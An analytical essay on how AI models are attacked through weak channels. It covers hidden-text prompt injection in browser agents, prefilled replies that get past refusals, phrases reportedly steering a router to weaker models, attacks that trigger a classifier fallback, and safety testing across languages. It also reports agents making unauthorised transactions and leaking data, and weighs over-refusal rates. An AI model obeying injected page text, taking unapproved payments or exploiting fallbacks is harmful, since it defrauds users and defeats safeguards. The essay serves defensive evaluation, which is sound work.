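Giving the agent a screenshot to compare with the accessibility text isn't enough to protect it. In the hidden-text attack on MobileRun, Gemma followed the instruction in 9 of 10 trials without screenshots and 10 of 10 with them. Qwen followed it in 7 of 10 without screenshots and 6 of 10 with them.

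A detector can instead look for injections in all page text. The accuracy and false-alarm rates in *BrowseSafe++* imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 96% of injections in accessibility trees but wrongly flagged 13.8% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 77% and wrongly flagged 4.8%. At GPT-6 Astra's false-alarm rate, someone who visits 50 similar clean pages a day would get about seven false alarms. A small detector trained for the job misclassified 1.7% of pages when it read them as code and 6.9% when it read them as accessibility trees, so developers need to test a detector on the form that the agent reads.

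Attackers can also revise their text. Injections that had succeeded on a few per cent of tasks reached an average success rate of 79% after a program rewrote them using the agent's responses. Some models followed injections that they could identify when asked.

An AI agent that treats all page text as untrusted doesn't have to decide which text is suspicious, but telling it to distrust the text isn't enough. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* also tested files in which sites tell AI systems how to describe them. These files influenced the systems' answers even when a system prompt marked the retrieved text as untrusted.

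*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which software replaces untrusted parts of the accessibility tree with variables. The model that plans the actions sees a placeholder instead of the text, so it can't follow any instructions the text contains. This works equally well for hidden and visible text. But an agent often has to read a page to decide what to do, and on a malicious site even the button labels are untrusted.

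If an agent asks for confirmation before paying $3 to an unknown seller, the user can still stop the fraud, whatever text caused the attempt. Asking before every click would be tiresome, though, and people would probably start approving requests without reading them. Confirmation therefore works best for payments, messages and passwords, and does little against a forced click on an advertisement.

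When Atlas launched, the software developer Simon Willison observed that its main defence seemed to be a user carefully watching the agent at all times. A blind user can't watch the pointer move, so a confirmation that names the amount and the recipient, and that a screen reader can read out, would serve them much better. Auto mode's automatic check on actions doesn't depend on sight.

### Why stripping labels would harm blind people

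If site owners deleted their accessibility labels, a screen reader would announce an icon only as "button", and a blind visitor would have to guess whether it searched the site or emptied the basket. Photos would have no description. Agents that read the page's code would still receive any instructions placed in comments and metadata.

An agent maker could remove labels only from the agent's copy of the page. This wouldn't affect people while they browse with a screen reader, but it would disadvantage those who delegate tasks to the agent. iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI’s New Atlas Browser on Mac* describes an agent mode that can fill in forms, write emails and compare products, all of which can be slow with a screen reader. Without labels, such an agent might press the wrong icon or leave out what a product photo shows, and a blind user would struggle to spot the mistake.

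The gain in security would be modest, since GPT-4 Turbo still clicked the pop-up in about two thirds of cases when the description was empty. A better rule is for the agent to use a label to identify a button but never to change its task. Software can enforce part of this by checking each action against the user's request. If the user asked for a summary, the agent has no reason to make a payment, whether the instruction came from alt text or a headline.

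## Older models, bare interfaces and automatic fallback

In Anthropic's browser tests, most of the successful attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 came after the system had switched to an older Claude model. This resembles a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes a system use an older, weaker version of itself. Security engineers have long known about such attacks, and the best-known example comes from web encryption.

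### POODLE, a downgrade attack on the web

Before a browser sends a password to a bank, the two agree on a protocol, the rules for encrypting what they send. By 2014 most connections used TLS, but nearly every browser still supported its predecessor, SSL 3.0, from 1996. Browsers kept it because some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a newer protocol. The browser would then retry with an older one, going back as far as SSL 3.0.

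A browser couldn't distinguish a faulty server from an attacker interrupting the connection, so someone controlling a café's Wi-Fi could block each connection attempt until the browser offered SSL 3.0. In October 2014, researchers at Google published POODLE, an attack that combined this trick with a flaw in the old protocol. SSL 3.0 filled out messages with padding and barely checked it, so an attacker could put other encrypted data in its place. The server accepted an altered message about once in 256 tries, and each acceptance revealed one character of a secret. Stealing a 16-character login cookie would take about 4,000 requests, which a script could make the browser send.

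The repair was to have the browser add a marker when it retries with an older protocol, identifying the attempt as a fallback. If the server supports a newer protocol, the retry was unnecessary and the server refuses the connection. Otherwise, it connects as before. An attacker can't remove the marker without being detected, because the browser and server check that their records of the negotiation match before they exchange any data.

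The signal worked only where both the browser and the server supported it, and it didn't fix SSL 3.0 itself. Browser makers soon disabled the protocol, which cut off the few sites that supported nothing newer.

The POODLE attack needed a fallback weaker than the main channel and a way for the attacker to trigger it. AI services also keep secondary versions for compatibility, cost and even safety, but these don't always meet both conditions.

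### The bare programming interface

Anyone with an API account can leave out the system prompt, so an attacker doesn't have to force a downgrade there. Anthropic's September 2026 tests compared Fable 5.1 on the API without a system prompt to Fable 5.1 in the consumer app, and also covered three other models. The table shows the share of harmful answers, calculated by subtracting each harmless response rate from 100%.

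| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, app | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 has the worst score of the four on the API and is almost tied for the best in the app. Its system prompt cuts harmful answers by a factor of 11, while Opus 5's cuts them by a factor of 2.5. A company that chose a model by its safety in the app could end up with the least safe one on its own service.

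The system prompt also makes the model refuse some harmless requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then in a million requests to Fable 5.1, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 unnecessary refusals, or about 70 for each harmful answer prevented. The true number of unnecessary refusals is much lower, because Anthropic's harmless test requests all touch on sensitive subjects and most real requests don't.

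Part of the API gap comes from answers that Anthropic's strict grading flags but some customers would want. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to give a drug dose for injection but explained how to make an injection safer. A charity that works with drug users might build its service on the API because it needs this information and the consumer app's instructions would interfere.

Most companies write a system prompt, so their results probably fall between the two columns, though a prompt that covers refunds and a friendly tone may include nothing about safety. Some of the production safeguards missing from these tests also work on the API. But the classifiers that make Fable switch models mainly cover cybersecurity, biology and AI development, so they would have little effect on the answers about drugs.

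### Prefilled answers

Someone using a chat app normally writes only their own messages. A developer using an API typically sends the whole conversation with each request, including the model's earlier replies, and can therefore invent some of them. Writing the model's words for it is called prefilling. In a full-turn prefill, the developer writes complete past replies, and in a partial-turn prefill, only the beginning of the next reply, which the model then continues.

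Developers have good uses for prefilling a reply. If the reply already begins with the opening bracket of a data file, the model will probably continue with data rather than a polite introduction. A prefill can also keep a fictional character's voice consistent.

It can also get past a refusal, because a model usually refuses in its first few words:

P(harmful answer) = P(reply starts by agreeing) × P(harm follows, given that start)

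Suppose a model begins by agreeing to 1% of harmful requests, and 90% of the answers that begin this way turn out to be harmful. The model then gives harmful answers to 0.9% of the requests. If a partial-turn prefill supplies the agreement, every answer begins with it, and the harmful share rises to 90%. Training the model to stop partway through a bad answer might reduce that share to 10%, which is still about eleven times the original 0.9%. Models tend to continue what is already written, which also helped the schema attacks and the encoded answers described earlier.

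Anthropic calls partial-turn prefill more powerful than full-turn prefill and no longer makes it generally available to outside users on Claude Opus 4.6 or newer models. Full-turn prefills remain a concern. In Anthropic's automated audit, where one AI model tests another in simulated conversations, the model behind Fable 5.1 was slightly more susceptible to them than Opus 5 and less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Some of these tests also inserted text into the model's private reasoning, which commercial customers can't do, so the scores may overstate the danger from customers.

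Withdrawing prefilling closes the gap only on the models that lose it. A company that keeps an older model because its software depends on prefilling remains exposed. Users of a downloadable model control all the text, so nobody can remove the feature. Developers who used prefills only to control the format can switch to structured output, as long as their schema allows a refusal.

### Did wording steer GPT-5 to weaker models?

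When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used several models under that name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router chooses based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs, and the user's instructions, such as a request to think hard. When a user reaches their usage limit, smaller "mini" versions take over.

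That month, the security company Adversa AI reported in *PROMISQROUTE* that attackers could exploit this. Adding a short phrase that asked for a quick reply would supposedly send a request to a cheaper, less protected model, where old jailbreaks worked again. The company called this a new class of vulnerability.

Its evidence is a series of screenshots. The default GPT-5 refused a complex jailbreak, then complied very quickly when the researchers added the phrase. When they selected the reasoning model themselves, it spent almost a minute on the request and refused. They inferred from the speed of the earlier answer that a much smaller model had produced it.

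That is a reasonable guess, but asking for a quick, casual answer could also make the same model reply faster and less carefully. Models' answers also vary between attempts, and Adversa AI gives no success rates over repeated trials. Another of its jailbreaks worked on the default GPT-5 without any routing phrase. The company admits it had no guarantee that the answer came from GPT-4o, the older model it had requested. A better test would have sent the same jailbreak many times to each model directly, with and without the phrase, and compared the results with those from ChatGPT.

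SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* repeated the claim with comments from Adversa AI's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, and named GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as models that might answer. OpenAI's system card describes only GPT-5 models behind the router and presents the new fast model as GPT-4o's replacement. Neither Adversa AI nor SecurityWeek includes a reply from OpenAI.

However, the system card supports the part of the claim about unequal protection. OpenAI added known jailbreaks to harmful requests and measured how often each model avoided an unsafe answer. The table converts these scores into rates of unsafe answers.

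| Type of request | GPT-5 reasoning model | GPT-5 fast model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% |

For non-violent crime, the fast model gave unsafe answers 13 times as often as the reasoning model, so an attacker would benefit greatly from being able to choose the fast model. But age doesn't explain the gap, because o3, an older reasoning model, did better than the new fast model on every row, and GPT-4o did about as well as the fast model that replaced it. OpenAI says its reasoning models are better at resisting attempts to bypass safety rules because they can reason about its policies before answering.

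Model size doesn't explain the weakness either, because a smaller model can be as safe as the one it replaces, or safer, at least in biology. On difficult biology prompts written by experts, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time and its mini version 6.4%. On a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic, the rates were 4.3% for the reasoning model and 3.2% for the mini version.

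An attacker gains less from steering the router if it already sends most requests to the fast model. If the router already sent 80% of jailbreaks about non-violent crime there, the average unsafe rate would be 0.8 × 6.6% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or about 5.4%. Steering every request to the fast model would raise it only to 6.6%. Adversa AI roughly estimates that cheap models answer most requests. If that is right, routing matters less as an attack than as a weakness that ordinary users face every day.

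Reaching the usage limit is a simpler way to force a downgrade, since a user only has to send messages. This weakens protection if the mini models are less safe, but the biology results suggest that they aren't necessarily.

Polyakov recommended a guardrail in front of the router, safer models behind it, or preferably both. OpenAI already used the same monitoring system for biology on the reasoning model and its mini version. In a deliberately hard test, the monitoring system's second stage caught 83.8% of the dangerous biology content it should have flagged. GPT-5 is several generations old, so these figures don't apply to ChatGPT's current models.

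### When the safeguard itself causes the fallback

Anthropic's Fable models switch to a less capable model because a classifier has judged the request too risky for the stronger one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works:

1. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories.
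2. If they flag offensive cybersecurity, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. If they flag biology, chemistry or certain work on building advanced AI models, it sends the request to Claude Opus 5.
3. The Opus model answers in the same conversation and handles later messages too, unless the user switches back.

Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request or pass it to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 sends some biology requests to Opus 5, and both models send some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

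Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, with no fallback. It classes these attempts as distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. If a user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. On the API, switching is off until the customer sets it up, and until then a flagged request stops.

### Telling users about the switch

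The apps now show a notice when the model has changed and label the reply with the model that wrote it. This is similar to the signal that fixed web encryption, except that the signal lets a server refuse a fallback, while the apps only tell the user after the switch.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with some safeguards that users could not see, then reversed the decision. It revised its account of the safeguards for AI development two days after publishing the model's system card. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's apology, which calls invisibility "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic also warned in the apology that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to make them trigger on more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

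Even a visible switch between models can be easy to miss. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) recalls that users in July thought Fable 5 had become less capable, until an outside tester found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

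A score that mixes two models can be too high or too low for the model being tested. If Fable solves 80% of tasks and Opus solves 60%, a test in which Opus handles a quarter of the tasks would report 75% for "Fable". A mixed score on a safety test may likewise describe neither model accurately.

### Is the substitute less safe?

Anthropic repeated its automated audit of Fable 5.1 with the classifiers and fallback switched on, using about 720 simulated investigations. Results on several measures were slightly worse because the fallback model more often behaved in ways Anthropic doesn't want. Anthropic says this model is also less capable of giving serious help with harm. It adds that, at such low scores, the measures mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help rather than how dangerous the help is.

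Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 doesn't isolate the effect of switching models after a block. Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, stopped at a block instead of switching, but it also ran without the cybersecurity classifiers, which made its score for harmful cybersecurity help slightly worse. A cleaner test would keep the classifiers the same and change only what happens after a block.

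Anthropic's reply is strongest for harms that require rare skill. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a fully working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw, in 98.0% of 250 trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. The cybersecurity substitute, Opus 4.8, is older still. However, the models in that test were much closer at finding flaws, so a switch reduces an attacker's ability to find them much less than the ability to exploit them.

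A dispute in June shows why this difference matters. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone for more than two weeks. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

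Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given nobody access to Fable's special abilities. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison rightly focuses on what an attacker gains beyond the tools already available.

Fallback withholds only the abilities that the substitute model lacks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends those requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same answer.

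An attacker can also combine a strong model with a weak one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 help with attacks on known vulnerabilities. Fable alone never produced a complete exploit, but in each of four sessions the testers got one by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and a less capable model for the parts that made them dangerous. All four successes took a lot of manual effort, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done comparable work on their own.

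Those testers supplied the second model themselves. Automatic fallback could make combining the two models easier, because Opus continues the same conversation and can presumably build on what Fable has already written. Tests of the fallback model should therefore include conversations in which Fable has already done part of the task, as well as fresh requests.

### The cost to biologists and patients

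Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that useful and dangerous work can look alike. For example, making some live vaccines means growing the germ they protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying a component of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it with a very broad one.

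People who asked ordinary health questions, such as what a blood test meant, therefore often got a less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches nearly everything it should, most of the requests that no longer trigger a fallback must have been harmless. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier generally does, but it gives no miss rate.

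The update didn't solve the problem for specialists. Fable still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Verified organisations can apply for looser safeguards. Everyone else gets a weaker answer and may pay for both the blocked request and the reply. Anthropic charges for biology requests it blocks before Fable starts to answer, to discourage people from probing the safeguards.

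Unnecessary switching affects other fields too. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flagged more harmless coding requests. paddo reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted unrelated tasks. For the next version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a scientific version of that test. The smaller gap is encouraging, but the two tests contain different tasks.

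Even so, a fallback is much better for these users than a refusal. A patient whose question triggers a false alarm still gets an answer from Opus 5, a capable model. This makes it easier for a developer to use a cautious classifier, which would be intolerable if every false alarm ended the conversation.

### When switching lowers the risk

The risk from a harmful request depends on how likely the model is to help and how much damage its help can do:

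risk = P(harmful answer) × damage

Switching from the main model to a substitute lowers the risk if the damage falls by a larger factor than the probability rises. The table's damage scores and its probabilities for the exploit are invented. Its probabilities for the stolen password are close to the success rates before and after a switch in Anthropic's browser test.

| Harm | Model | Chance of success | Damage | Risk |
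|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced exploit | Main | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Advanced exploit | Substitute | 5% | 20 | 1.0 |
| Stolen password | Main | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Stolen password | Substitute | 12% | 10 | 1.2 |

The substitute model is more willing to help with the exploit but much worse at it, so the risk halves. Sending a password to a stranger takes no special skill, so the damage stays the same and the risk rises twelvefold. Anthropic's point about capability therefore applies to weapons and advanced hacking, but not to prompt injection or simple fraud.

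The browser results could make the fallback model look worse than a fair comparison would. Attacks that trigger a classifier may be stronger than the rest, and testers had developed all the attacks against Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8. Eight of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test came without a switch to the fallback model, so paddo's claim that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on that model is too strong.

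Any fallback adds some risk compared with an outright refusal, since the substitute model might give a harmful answer. The added risk from a malicious user is small, because they could select Opus from the menu and ask it directly. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page can't choose the model, so when the user has picked Fable, the attacker benefits only if something makes the system switch.

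The classifiers may provide that opportunity, because they also check what the model reads. A page containing text about hacking could trigger the switch to Opus 4.8, and instructions elsewhere on the page would then reach the weaker model. This would closely resemble POODLE, with the web page in place of the café's Wi-Fi. Anthropic's results don't show whether an attacker could do this reliably. Its extra browser safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 to zero in the same scenarios.

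The notice about the switch offers little protection when an agent is working, because the user may not be watching. A safer response would depend on where the flagged text came from. Opus can answer if the user typed it, but if it came from a web page, the agent could stop, or continue without access to passwords and payments until the user approves the switch.

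## Which channels developers and public bodies test

Anthropic's browser test let the system switch models, which is how the company learned that Fable 5.1's fallback model was easier to attack. A test that ran only Fable 5.1 would probably have missed most of the successful attacks. If nobody tests a channel, its weaknesses stay unknown until an attacker or an ordinary user comes across them.

Developers organise their system cards and model cards mainly by subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, separately assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Developers report results for particular channels less consistently. The table covers three models released in September 2026 and OpenAI's voice models from July.

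| Model | Channel | Published safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Languages | One rate for seven languages together |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | API and app | A separate rate for each |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Images | Browser attacks through screenshots, combined with attacks through page text |
| GPT-6 Astra | Images | Scores for requests that combine text and pictures |
| GPT-6 Astra | Agent instructions | Rates with and without the default instructions |
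| GPT-Live-1 | Speech | Scores on real recordings and artificial speech |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Languages | Change since the previous model, all languages together |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Images | Change since the previous model |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's November card, which again has sections on harmful requests and on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Anthropic says the new model is better at vision, which is a reason to repeat any image test, since the model may follow harmful requests in pictures that its predecessor couldn't make out.

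### Seven languages

Anthropic tests harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The seven languages use six scripts, so the test has a fair chance of catching a problem with a script. But all seven have far more text online than Hausa or Twi, and none belongs to the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Several studies described earlier found some of the weakest protection in those three languages.

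The card also includes results for two multilingual knowledge exams, GMMLU and MILU. The public version of GMMLU covers 42 languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A developer that uses all of it could also ask its model harmful questions in the same 42 languages and compare exam scores with refusal rates. If safety training generalizes less widely than ability does, the languages to worry about are those with high exam scores and low refusal rates.

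### What a pooled rate can hide

A single rate for seven languages does limit how bad any one of them can be. If each of k languages supplies the same number of prompts, and p is the pooled share of harmful answers, then

harmful share in the worst language ≤ k × p

On the API without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's pooled share of harmful answers was 5.33%, so the share in the worst language could be as high as 37% if all the harmful answers were in that language. In the consumer app, the pooled share was 0.47%, which puts the limit at about 3.3%. The app result is therefore reassuring for all seven languages, but the API result leaves room for a serious gap between them. Anthropic's margin of error of 0.73 points on the API rate doesn't rule out such a gap, because it describes the uncertainty in the average and not the spread between languages.

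Anthropic reports that 99.90% of the model's answers to single harmful requests about child safety were harmless on the API. This figure pools the languages tested, but if each had the same number of prompts, none could have had a harmful share above about 0.7%. In longer conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of cases on the API, compared with 100% in the app. Anthropic's description of its multi-turn tests doesn't name the languages, so the 0.7% limit applies only to single requests.

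Pooling more languages would broaden the test but make the published figure less informative. With 20 languages, a pooled rate of 5.33% would be possible even if every request in one of them got a harmful answer.

Publishing the separate rates would solve this and take little extra testing, since each prompt's language is already known. Anthropic already breaks the results down by subject to some extent. Besides illegal drugs, it names disordered eating and targeted violence as smaller causes of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5.

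A change in a score pooled across languages is even harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's multilingual score for Gemini 3.8 Flash got worse by 5.4 points. If the test weighted ten languages equally, that could mean a 5.4-point loss in every language, or a 54-point loss in one and no change in the others.

### An audit mostly in English

Anthropic's automated audit checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, and also looks for behaviour such as deceiving users, accepting false claims of authority and bypassing approval steps. One AI model plays the user and can set up tools, rewrite the system prompt or restart the conversation, and another scores the result on several dozen measures. For Fable 5.1, the company ran about 4,100 of these investigations, based on about 2,100 scenarios.

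Anthropic lists language among the audit's blind spots. Most of the investigations are in English, so the results under-weight any misbehaviour that is more common in other languages. Suppose 90% of investigations were in English, with bad behaviour in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. The overall rate would be 1.9%, compared with 5.5% if half the investigations were in other languages.

Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, but the same imbalance affects comparisons. A new model could behave slightly better in English and much worse in Korean and still get a better overall score. The language studies described earlier don't fill this gap, because they tested whether models refuse harmful requests. A model may refuse to help with a weapon in Hausa and still falsely tell a Hausa speaker that it has finished a task.

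Running the audit in Hausa would require translated scenarios, a model that can play the user convincingly in Hausa, and a scoring model that can detect misleading answers in that language. Anthropic says it is working on the audit's limitations.

### Pictures, speech and default instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of disallowed requests that combine text with images. Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its one decline, on hateful content, was not statistically significant. OpenAI first used this test for ChatGPT Agent, released in 2025. It has since introduced harder tests for typed requests because models scored too well on the older ones for the results to show much progress. The image test is as old as those and may have the same problem. It also can't show whether putting a given request in a picture makes the model more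 likely to comply, because its requests combine words and pictures.

OpenAI makes a more useful comparison for agents. It tested models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, where vague instructions and complicated permissions could lead them to do damage. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user for approval. The policy is on by default for users. The table shows how often something went wrong.

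| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, default policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, default policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Sol depended heavily on the policy, which cut unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. A company that built its own agent on Sol and left the policy out would have had a much more dangerous product than the default one. Astra was safer than Sol both with and without the policy, and its own results differed little between the two conditions. Customers choosing a model need this comparison, which a single figure for the default product wouldn't provide.

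OpenAI covers some channels in separate system cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists one card for GPT-Live-1.1, a newer voice model, and another for ChatGPT Images 2.6, while the main cards cover the models behind typed chat. However, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a section on vision. Separate cards allow tests designed for each product, but they make it hard to tell whether speaking is less safe than typing. A comparison would require testing both channels with the same requests and grading the responses in the same way, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o in 2024.

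### Joint testing in ten languages

Governments have also tested models across languages. In 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint test of two open-weight models by members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, including Japan, Kenya, France and the United Kingdom. The test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The team translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An automated judge and people both graded the answers.

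Protection and the automated judge's reliability both varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants recommended translations adapted to local culture, tougher checks on the judge's instructions and clearer guidelines for the human graders.

A judge that is less accurate in one language than another can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers in English and 10% in Telugu, the measured rates will be 6.9% and 14.5%. A judge that misses harmful answers in Telugu could instead hide a real gap. Finding out whether a measured gap is real requires people to grade a sample of answers in every language.

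The exercise included Swahili and Telugu, which are not among Anthropic's seven languages, and its method is published. But results for two open-weight models don't carry over to the commercial models that most people use.

### What researchers study

Academic research could cover the languages that developers leave out, but it has much the same bias. In 2025, Yong and new colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety from 2020 to 2024. English dominated, and the gap between it and other languages was growing. Even other languages with plenty of training text got little attention. Researchers rarely studied any other language on its own, and those who studied only English often didn't say so.

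The last habit makes the gap harder to see, because a reader may mistake a result about English for a result about the model in general. Studying a language only as one of many can also miss local harms, because large multilingual tests usually start from English prompts. Such a test can show that a familiar request succeeds more often in Hausa than in English, but not which dangerous requests Hausa speakers would make. Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks found that these local harms are often missing.

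### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires developers to evaluate them in the modalities (types of input or output, such as text, images or sound) relevant to each systemic risk. Developers therefore have to test speech if spoken requests matter to a risk. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers the code.

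The code's measure on evaluations doesn't list languages, so developers choose which ones to test. The chapter also requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. Translation is one of the simplest jailbreaks, which makes this requirement a reasonable argument for testing many languages.

The code also doesn't cover failures such as a bad reply to a Hausa speaker who asks about an overdose. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

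### Is selective testing good enough?

Developers can't test every language thoroughly. Models respond in hundreds of languages, qualified native speakers are scarce in many of them, and reviewers have to read unpleasant material. Automated judges are cheaper, but they are least reliable in the languages where qualified reviewers are hardest to find. It may therefore be more useful to test seven languages carefully than to run a careless test in a hundred.

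Results in one language are also evidence about others. Wang and colleagues found that many languages share a refusal mechanism, so good refusals in French make good refusals in Italian more likely. But the shared mechanism was least effective in languages such as Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, so testing only well-resourced languages leaves out the ones for which this inference is least safe.

OpenAI takes half of the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it didn't use to produce training data, which shows whether the protection extends to unfamiliar attacks. A developer could likewise leave a few languages out of safety training and test the model in them. A good score in those languages would be better evidence about the hundreds of untested languages than a good score in languages included in that training.

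Workload is a weaker objection to testing for large gaps, which matter most to an attacker, than to measuring small ones. A tester needs about 435 prompts in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%, but only about 50 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%. A native speaker taking two minutes per answer could grade 50 in under two hours. A hundred languages would take about 170 hours, plus the time to translate the prompts. The results would be imprecise, since 50 answers with no failures could still mean a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Separate rates for all 16 of Anthropic's policy areas would need 16 times as many prompts.

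Developers may also hesitate to publish a list of the languages in which their safeguards are weakest, since attackers could use it. The list would help attackers little, because they can already find these languages easily. A hospital choosing a chatbot for Swahili speakers would find it much harder to run its own tests. Where a gap is severe, the developer could tell customers and public testers first and publish the figure after fixing the gap.

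## How to equalise protection without closing the channel

A developer that finds a severe gap in its Swahili safeguards can retrain the model to refuse more consistently across languages, but that takes time and does not improve the classifiers around the model. The developer can also convert each request into a form the existing classifier handles well, build a classifier that handles every form, or restrict what people can do through the weak channel until tests show it is safe.

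### Convert and check

The cheapest method reuses the safeguards of the main channel:

1. A converter turns the request into typed English. It may be a speech recogniser, a translator, a program that reads words in pictures, or a decoder for formats such as Base64.
2. The main classifier checks the English version.
3. If the request passes, the model answers the original.
4. The system converts the reply in the same way and checks it before the user receives it.

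A clumsy translation doesn't make the answer worse, because the model works from the original. The developer needs a translator that can handle Igala but doesn't need safety data in that language.

Conversion loses information, though. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in typed English, and the conversion keeps the relevant meaning 90% of the time. If the classifier misses everything that the conversion garbles, it catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the share that gets through rises from 5% to 14.5%. Conversion can still be the best option. Here it beats a classifier that reads the original language directly and catches 80%, and it would do so as long as it kept the meaning more than about 84% of the time.

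An attacker can do better than the average, however, by looking for slang or spellings that the translator garbles and the model understands.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, compared translating text into English before classifying it with classifying it in the original language. It tested both on insults and hate speech in 17 languages. Translating first worked better in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifiers had been trained on a different kind of text from the test data, but in only three of seven when they had been trained on the same kind. This is indirect evidence about chatbots, because insults differ from requests for help with a crime.

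In this study, the advantage of translating first grew with translation quality and the amount of web text in the language, so it was smallest for the languages that most need help. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), nevertheless cites the study as showing that translating first works better for most low-resource languages.

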